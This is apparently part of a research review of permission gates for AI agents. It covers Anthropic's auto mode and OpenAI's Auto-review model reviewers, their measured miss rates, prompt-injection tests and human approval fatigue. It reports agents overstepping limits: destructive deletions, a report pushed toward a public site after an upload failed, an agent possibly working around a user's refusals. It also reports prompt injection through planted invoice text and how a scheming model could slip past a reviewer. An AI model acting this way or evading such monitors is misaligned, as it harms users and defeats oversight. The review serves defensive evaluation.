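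These errors would add to the weak protection in the experiment, where the mapping was correct by design. They occurred with ordinary tools, and Yan did not test misleading descriptions written by an attacker. The proxy also labels a whole tool and ignores the details of each call, so it could not tell a €60 payment from one of €4,200. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A small firm with one payment tool can avoid the mapper's errors by labelling the tool itself.

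### Rules learned from past answers

If people are reluctant to write firm rules, software could infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imaginary assistant should share particular data with particular tools. They then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier choices and those of people who had chosen similarly.

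The model was right 85.1% of the time. It shared data in about 15% of the cases where the person had said never to share it, and withheld data in about 15% of the cases where the person had said always to share it. When it predicted only where it was confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but this covered about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. With no past answers to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than the 69% it would have been if it had always shared. With answers to between one and four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

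Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of responses on average. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the other 55% or so, in which people decided for that occasion and wanted the assistant to ask again. As in Yan's experiment, many people did not want to make a lasting decision.

The model also did poorly with requests for payment methods, predicting correctly for only 59% of them, mainly because it withheld data that people had agreed to share. For the accounts agent, such errors would lead to extra prompts rather than lost money, although Wu and colleagues studied access to data, not payments.

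More fundamentally, a system trained on users' past answers may learn their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A system trained on the approvals in Yan's experiment would likewise learn to let the assistant read private messages.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. After each approval or refusal, the agent updates a score based on 13 features of the proposed action, such as its size, whether it affects security and how the developer answered similar requests. Actions that score above 0.90 run silently, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer's approval. Those in between run and appear in a summary afterwards. Reporting actions only after they run suits code better than payments, because a developer can change code back.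 The agent also enforces fixed rules that the learned score cannot override.

The evidence for Hedwig is thin, and none of it comes from tests with real users. The researchers trained it on 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer and ran two small programming tasks once each. Hedwig asked about all four changes that another AI model judged worth checking, and about two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instruction file, asked about two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, Hedwig interrupted four times when no check was needed, while Claude Code never did.

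*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants across three scenarios, also with simulated users. It found that user input could make agents considerably safer and that AI help could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every scenario. According to Yan, one of the six assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and those rules did not always fit later cases.

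Yan suggests letting the software propose a narrow rule and the user confirm it. If the owner had approved the same supplier's monthly invoice six times, the gate could offer to allow one payment a month to that account, up to €4,500. She would be deciding a specific question based on real cases. Yan did not test the idea. Six careless approvals would be a bad basis for a rule, so the gate should also show her the invoices.

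### Changing a rule, and knowing whether it applies

Even a well-chosen rule gives users limited protection if the product applies it inconsistently. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude's chatbot in May and June 2026, it offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. It once created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. The researchers concluded that an AI model was sometimes deciding in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by removing access to the tool. They could not inspect the software, and the product may have changed since.

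ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the opposite problem. It asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and they couldn't approve any in advance. The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which used a remote browser.

People also need to be able to withdraw rules, because a supplier they trust today may not be trustworthy next year. Only six of the 21 systems in the survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder in an existing session.

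Deleting a rule may not be enough to end access either. In AC4A, two permissions can cover the same data, so removing one doesn't end access if the other still grants it. The firm's owner could have the same problem if she deleted a special rule for a supplier she no longer trusts. The general rule for known payees would still allow payments of up to €500, so she would also need to add the supplier to her list of blocked payees.

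## Can a second model take the approver's place?

Participants in Yan's experiment, working under their own rules, approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. Anthropic and OpenAI now let users send such requests to a model reviewer instead. Anthropic released a preview of its version, auto mode for Claude Code, in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. Both keep the approval gate. The written rules still run first, and the model reviewer answers most of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the user.

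### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode sorts proposed actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match one of the user's narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once.
3. Everything else goes to the model reviewer. This includes typed commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files outside the project.

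A payment through the bank's tool would go to the reviewer, and so would most typed commands, even if the user has a very broad allow rule. Claude Code ignores such rules while auto mode is on because they in effect allow everything. For example, a rule that allows every Python program also allows programs that delete files or send them elsewhere.

The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works in two stages. First it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model reads the same material again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is seldom needed.

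Both stages follow the same written criteria. The reviewer judges what an action would do, so if the agent writes a program and runs it, the reviewer considers the program's contents. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletions, switching off logs, or sending data to a service the user never named. The reviewer then decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

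### What the reviewer can see

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. At launch, Claude Code removed everything else from its input, including the agent's explanations and tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages.

The agent's explanations could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. An agent about to delete a job might write that the job definitely belongs to the user, and a reviewer that read this might believe it. Tool results are a risk because they can contain planted instructions. If the agent obeys an instruction in a file to send the user's passwords to a web address, the reviewer, which never sees the file, can still block the action because the user did not ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

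When Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the reviewer worse at spotting overreach. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer cannot check where a detail came from. Suppose the firm's owner writes "pay this month's supplier invoices". The reviewer receives only her sentence and a call to pay €4,200 to a certain account. Without the invoice or the supplier's record, it cannot check whether the account number is the supplier's or a forger's. A rules engine that looks up the payee would do better here.

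A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still passes the text on. The reviewer also checks any task that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so without this check everything that agent did would look authorised.

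### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.

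Usually nobody has to step in, but a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program stops instead, because there is nobody to ask.

This makes false alarms much less disruptive than if each one interrupted someone. The agent loses one attempt and usually finds another route. But an agent attempting something harmful also gets more attempts, and the limit on refusals is partly meant to stop it from retrying until one is approved.

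### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. The reviewer then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

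The second stage only looks at actions the fast filter has flagged. It can release them but can't block anything new, so it can only reduce false alarms and add misses. The figures imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the reviewer had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier. Careful reasoning gives the reviewer more chances to arrive at a mistaken justification of this kind. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no change whose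 benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

### What the rates mean when harm is rare

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. At the published rates for both stages, the reviewer blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40. It blocks 83% of the harmful ones, which is about eight, and lets two through. The share of blocks that are correct is

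8.3 / (8.3 + 40.0) = 17%

So about five out of six refusals are false alarms, even though the reviewer blocks only one harmless action in 250. The fast filter alone would raise about 849 false alarms for nine catches, so only 1% of its refusals would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | False alarms | Caught | Missed | Refusals that are correct |
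|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

If the firm's owner had to review every refusal, she would mostly see harmless actions and could easily get used to approving them without checking. That is a good reason to let the agent try another approach before asking her.

The number of refusals is also poor evidence that a reviewer works. Since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a refusal, and Anthropic cites this as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". Those refusals could equally be false alarms. To find out, Gusto would have to check what the agents were trying to do.

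### OpenAI's Auto-review

Nobody reviews what Codex does inside its sandbox. To act outside it, for example to reach the network or change a file elsewhere, Codex has to ask, and Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. Calls to external tools also go to the second agent if their settings require approval, so it could review the invoice payment too.

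OpenAI gives its reviewer more to read than Anthropic does. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. For the €4,200 payment, this reviewer could compare the account number with the supplier's record if the agent had looked up that record. But it might also read the forged invoice, including any instructions an attacker had planted in it.

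After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it reviews the retry, but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

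*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of a reviewer running on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of internal traffic. The researchers compared its decisions with users' approvals, so a refusal means the reviewer disagreed with a person, who may have been wrong.

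The researchers relied mainly on invented cases of harmful actions, because real traffic contained too few. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of actions caused by injected instructions. The second figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%. They write that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow those actions.

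OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI's cases were invented, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, where an action tends to look like a sensible next step. The two reviewers also handle different requests. In an internal snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, more than nine in ten never left the sandbox and so never reached Auto-review.

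Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the system as a guarantee. In testing, they found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. They do not expect the system to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, carried out the first independent evaluation of auto mode, shortly after its release. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests about deploying and running software. In each one the user's aim was clear, but the request left open which targets the agent should touch, how far the effects might reach or how risky the work was. In attempting these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

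Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to files inside the project, which run without review. For example, when agents could not find the usual command for cleaning up old files, they often edited the system's record files directly. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions on these clean-up tasks.

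The reviewer also did poorly with the other 160 actions. It missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It blocked harmful and harmless actions at almost the same rate, so a refusal was almost no help in telling whether an action was authorised.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues note. Anthropic measured misses on overreach from its employees' ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench consists entirely of requests where it is hard to tell what the user agreed to. That difficulty caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. AmPermBench's overall figure also counts file edits, which auto mode deliberately leaves to version control. How often a firm would see such failures depends on how its staff write instructions. "Pay this month's supplier invoices" is closer to the requests in AmPermBench than "pay invoice 1047, €4,200, to the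 account on file".

### Newer independent tests

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at different weaknesses. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how many unnecessary actions a reviewer would allow if an agent proposed them. For each of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, they generated tool calls that the task did not need. They weighted these calls by potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

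With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight. Four other defences, including AC4A, allowed between 8% and 11% with the same model. Permitting every tool a task needs, with any payee or amount, would have allowed 36%.

On the other hand, auto mode rarely refused calls that the tasks permitted. Across three runs it refused between 1% and 3% of 316 such calls, while the others refused 5% to 32%. This fits its purpose, since Anthropic designed it to stop destructive actions and leaks, which do not include a needless check of an account balance.

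In one task, which resembles the accounts agent's work, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and change the rent payment to match, from 1,100 to 1,200. Auto mode allowed the change to 1,200 and refused changes to 0 and 0.01, whereas AC4A allowed all three. But even a reviewer that has not read the notice can tell that a rent of 0.01 looks wrong, and it might miss an incorrect rent of 1,300.

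The comparison has limits. Auto mode could only judge calls that Claude Code's agent actually issued, so it was scored on a smaller set than the others. In 73% of their tests, the researchers also had to decide for themselves whether a call was necessary, because they could not confirm it from the benchmark.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested commands whose danger does not show in their text. For example, if a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program, the standard command, "make clean && make", follows a recipe stored in the project. That recipe may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that sees only the command has to give the same answer in both cases.

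The researchers ran Claude Code with auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran without approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on other companies' models, so these results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, so the comparison is approximate.

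Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. Caper blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

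In a version of Caper outside Claude Code, a reviewer that predicted a command's effects from the files let little harm through but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. When it had the report of what had actually happened, it blocked 1.0% of those tasks.

Wu and colleagues were testing their own method, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how it worked. The method also requires actions that can be undone. It would not help with the invoice, because nobody can make a €4,200 transfer as a trial and then take it back. The payment request already shows the transfer's immediate effect, and the reviewer's difficulty is finding out whose account would receive the money.

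### Later changes to auto mode

Anthropic has since divided the reviewer's block rules into two kinds. A hard denial applies whatever the user says. The built-in example is sending private data outside, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A listed exception or an explicit request for the exact action overrides a soft denial. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

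With a hard denial, the model doesn't have to judge consent, which is where most of the known misses arose. This helps only with the actions that hard denials cover, and a model still has to interpret their wording. For something that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the rules engine, like the owner's rule against blocked payees.

The reviewer also receives more information than it did in March. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives details of the work at risk, and before code leaves the machine, it is told whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic made changes of this kind after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted made-up attacks into real programming sessions.

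Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks and withheld others for a second test. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the withheld attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could not adjust the reviewer to fit them. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

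Outside researchers have reported defeating such reviewers, so results on new attacks matter. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, another testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

There are several reasons for caution about this result:

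- The Claude models hardly needed auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the test shows mainly that the models themselves resisted these attacks.
- If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. But they were repetitions of 72 scenarios, and for a new scenario the limit is closer to 4%.
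- The attackers had refined their methods against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test does not show what someone could achieve by working against the newer models directly.
- Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

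In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 paid testers. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the injection result, and describes one attack but does not see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm in the wrong hands.

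The autumn studies cover only part of what he asked for, and neither repeats the Trajectory Labs test. Sharma and colleagues counted how many of the calls that the attackers in their benchmark wanted would be allowed by each defence. Auto mode would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks, but fewer may have succeeded, because the agent would also have had to obey the planted instructions for an attack to succeed. Wu and colleagues included planted instructions among their 682 tasks, but they tested other companies' models.

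### The current defaults

Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026, and from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

By late November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the default on every plan, including Enterprise, for Claude Code version 2.1.283 or later in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users who have chosen another default keep it. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law still start in manual mode. From version 2.1.302, automated runs without a user also start in manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

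The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the error rates from March are for an older model and older instructions. Anthropic's August post and documentation do not give the same three measurements for the current version. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

Codex uses Auto-review if its settings name it as the reviewer, according to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026.

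Anthropic tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Ask rules still apply in auto mode. The firm's owner could therefore let the model reviewer handle the agent's web searches and routine emails, and keep an ask rule for the payment tool so that the €4,200 request still comes to her.

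## How carefully do people review the requests they are shown?

Holding the €4,200 payment protects the firm only if the owner reads the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company thinks a rate this high means many people click by reflex, but it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

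If most prompts are safe, the approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully people review them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, only 0.1 percentage points fewer than someone who approves everything without looking. At 97%, users refuse 30 prompts in 1,000. Some of those refusals may prevent harm, but people also refuse harmless commands because they would rather do the job another way. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people became less careful, but it could also be because the agent improved or because the two figures cover different users.

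The rate also leaves out the prompts people have switched off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Researchers can only find out how carefully people read requests by showing them some that are known to be dangerous and counting the refusals.

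### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode, the model reviewer in Claude Code, also judged the same commands.

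The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, whereas testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
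| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model missed, about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with nearly 15% of the commands that the model caught. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the model's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the model missed were probably harder for people too. Together, the testers and the model would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the model alone.

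Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment at random. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so some of the testers who reached 50 may have been careless from the start.

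Anthropic published these results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The conditions also favoured the model:

- The testers had no code or money of their own at risk, and they were working in an unfamiliar project, where it is harder to notice that something is out of place.
- The commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the real overreach of which auto mode missed 17% in March.
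- Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this test. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

The artificial setting probably made people look less careful than they are. In *Alice in Warningland*, a study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) review earlier laboratory experiments in which participants often clicked through such warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own bank passwords did. Anthropic's testers had similar reasons to continue, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Even so, this bias would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

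The study is therefore good evidence that people who are busy with something else miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts. It is much weaker evidence about how people review requests like the owner's invoice. A command that destroys data is wrong for almost any user, and a model can recognise it without knowing the person. Whether a payment is wrong may depend on something only the owner knows, such as a phone call in which the supplier agreed to wait until next month.

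Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that a model can only infer what a user wants from an imprecise request, whereas the user can state it directly, and that better models cannot supply the missing information. They also cite current practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. The last count soon went out of date, because auto mode does much of this checking and has since become a default. The argument about missing information still stands, but it shows only that the owner could catch an error the model can't, and she can do so only if she reviews the request. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who does review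 every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

The August post also compares real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

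Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the testers, these people were doing their own work. But they had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The comparison would then favour manual approval.

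The grading could be biased too. A model that grades how explicitly the user asked for something could wrongly classify an action as authorized, as auto mode's reviewer often did in March. Some of auto mode's misses would then not count as unrequested harm. Human graders could help settle this by checking the grades without knowing which mode each session used. Until then, the comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study, where everyone saw a prompt that was known to be dangerous.

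### Why people stop reading

People approved permission requests without reading them long before there were AI agents. In 2011, Android listed the permissions an app requested once, before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*, 2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the permissions existed.

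Comprehension was also a problem, as only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Felt and colleagues explain that a person must notice a warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and act on it, and that if any step fails, the others don't matter. An owner who studies every payment request still gains little if she doesn't know that a changed account number is a common sign of fraud.

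One in five laboratory participants could describe in detail an occasion when they had cancelled installing an app because of the permissions it requested. Felt and colleagues thought such people might protect other users by posting reviews of bad apps. Someone approving an agent's action usually has no such help, because nobody else sees the request.

The browser study's results are more hopeful. Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The data came from ordinary browsing, so a laboratory setting could not affect the results. People heeded most warnings about malicious software and phishing, continuing past between 9% and 23% of them. They continued past 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's about a site's security certificate, which is supposed to prove the site's identity.

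This field data doesn't support Wang and colleagues' statement that people click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them, though a 2009 laboratory experiment with older browsers did find figures that high. Clicking through is also not always careless. A fifth of the Firefox users who continued past a certificate warning first changed a default setting, so they must have made some kind of choice.

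One likely reason for the difference between the types of warning is how often each type is correct. Nearly every malware or phishing warning was correct, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that someone had set up a website badly. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox stored the user's exception by default. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. They also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more, so programmers who use Claude Code may be no more careful than other people.

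Like certificate warnings, approval prompts for agents come often, and nearly all of them are for harmless actions. People tend to respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. The owner may approve the €4,200 request because it looks like the last forty.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it, is a separate problem. The owner may read the request but not compare the account number with her records, because the agent has always copied account numbers correctly. Changing how the prompt looks might help with habituation, but it does nothing about automation bias unless it also makes the number easier to check. Research on automation bias began with older kinds of automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 paper on complacency and bias is a standard reference, and designers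 of approval prompts cite it when they warn against giving reviewers a summary they cannot verify.

### What programmers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use programming agents at work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

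One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, read nothing and tested the result afterwards. Trust also played a part, since 31.8% of survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably several times.

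People probably overstate how carefully they review requests. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. The participants were also volunteers recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities, so they may have had stronger views on permissions than most users.

The survey suggests that people sensibly give some requests more attention than others. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is true, the owner is more likely to read a request for an unusual payment than a routine one. A forged invoice that copies a regular supplier's usual bill is dangerous because it looks routine.

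Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because someone who has clicked "allow" twenty times may have been tired or in a hurry.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on working. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users say whether they object to one action or to the whole approach. If the owner refuses a payment because the goods never arrived, she doesn't want the agent to try again with a different payment method.

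### What went wrong in reported accidents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

Problems with the user's review of requests contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched to what programmers call "YOLO mode" (you only live once), in which the agent never asks for approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

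In most of these cases, people had no prompt to misread because they had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. A catch rate measured on people who still get prompts doesn't account for these cases. Users may remove a gate that prompts them too often, and it then catches nothing.

Careful reading would not have helped with the uninformative prompts. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows any code in that file to run. Another prompt, in Codex, showed a long script for replacing one word in a file and included an option to stop future prompts about the editing command it used.

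Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack were unrecoverable, and more than half of those were a total loss of the data. These percentages cover only cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute.

### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

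Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes once per task, before any work has been done, when changing it takes little effort. It also describes the job in terms the user understands.

This shows that the same people can be demanding reviewers, but not that they spot danger better in plans, because most of the rejections could be about the choice of method. Anthropic's study did not test whether people notice a harmful step deliberately put into a plan. A plan also only describes what the agent intends to do, so the gate still has to check the tool calls that follow.

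For the accounts agent, the equivalent is a list of the month's payments. The owner could go through 14 invoices together and see that one supplier's bill has doubled since last month, which is easier than judging 14 separate requests that arrive while she is doing other things. But she might approve the whole list after checking only the total, so the list should highlight anything that has changed, such as an account number.

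### Stating the consequence

A prompt usually describes the next action, but sometimes the danger comes from an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the firm's. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

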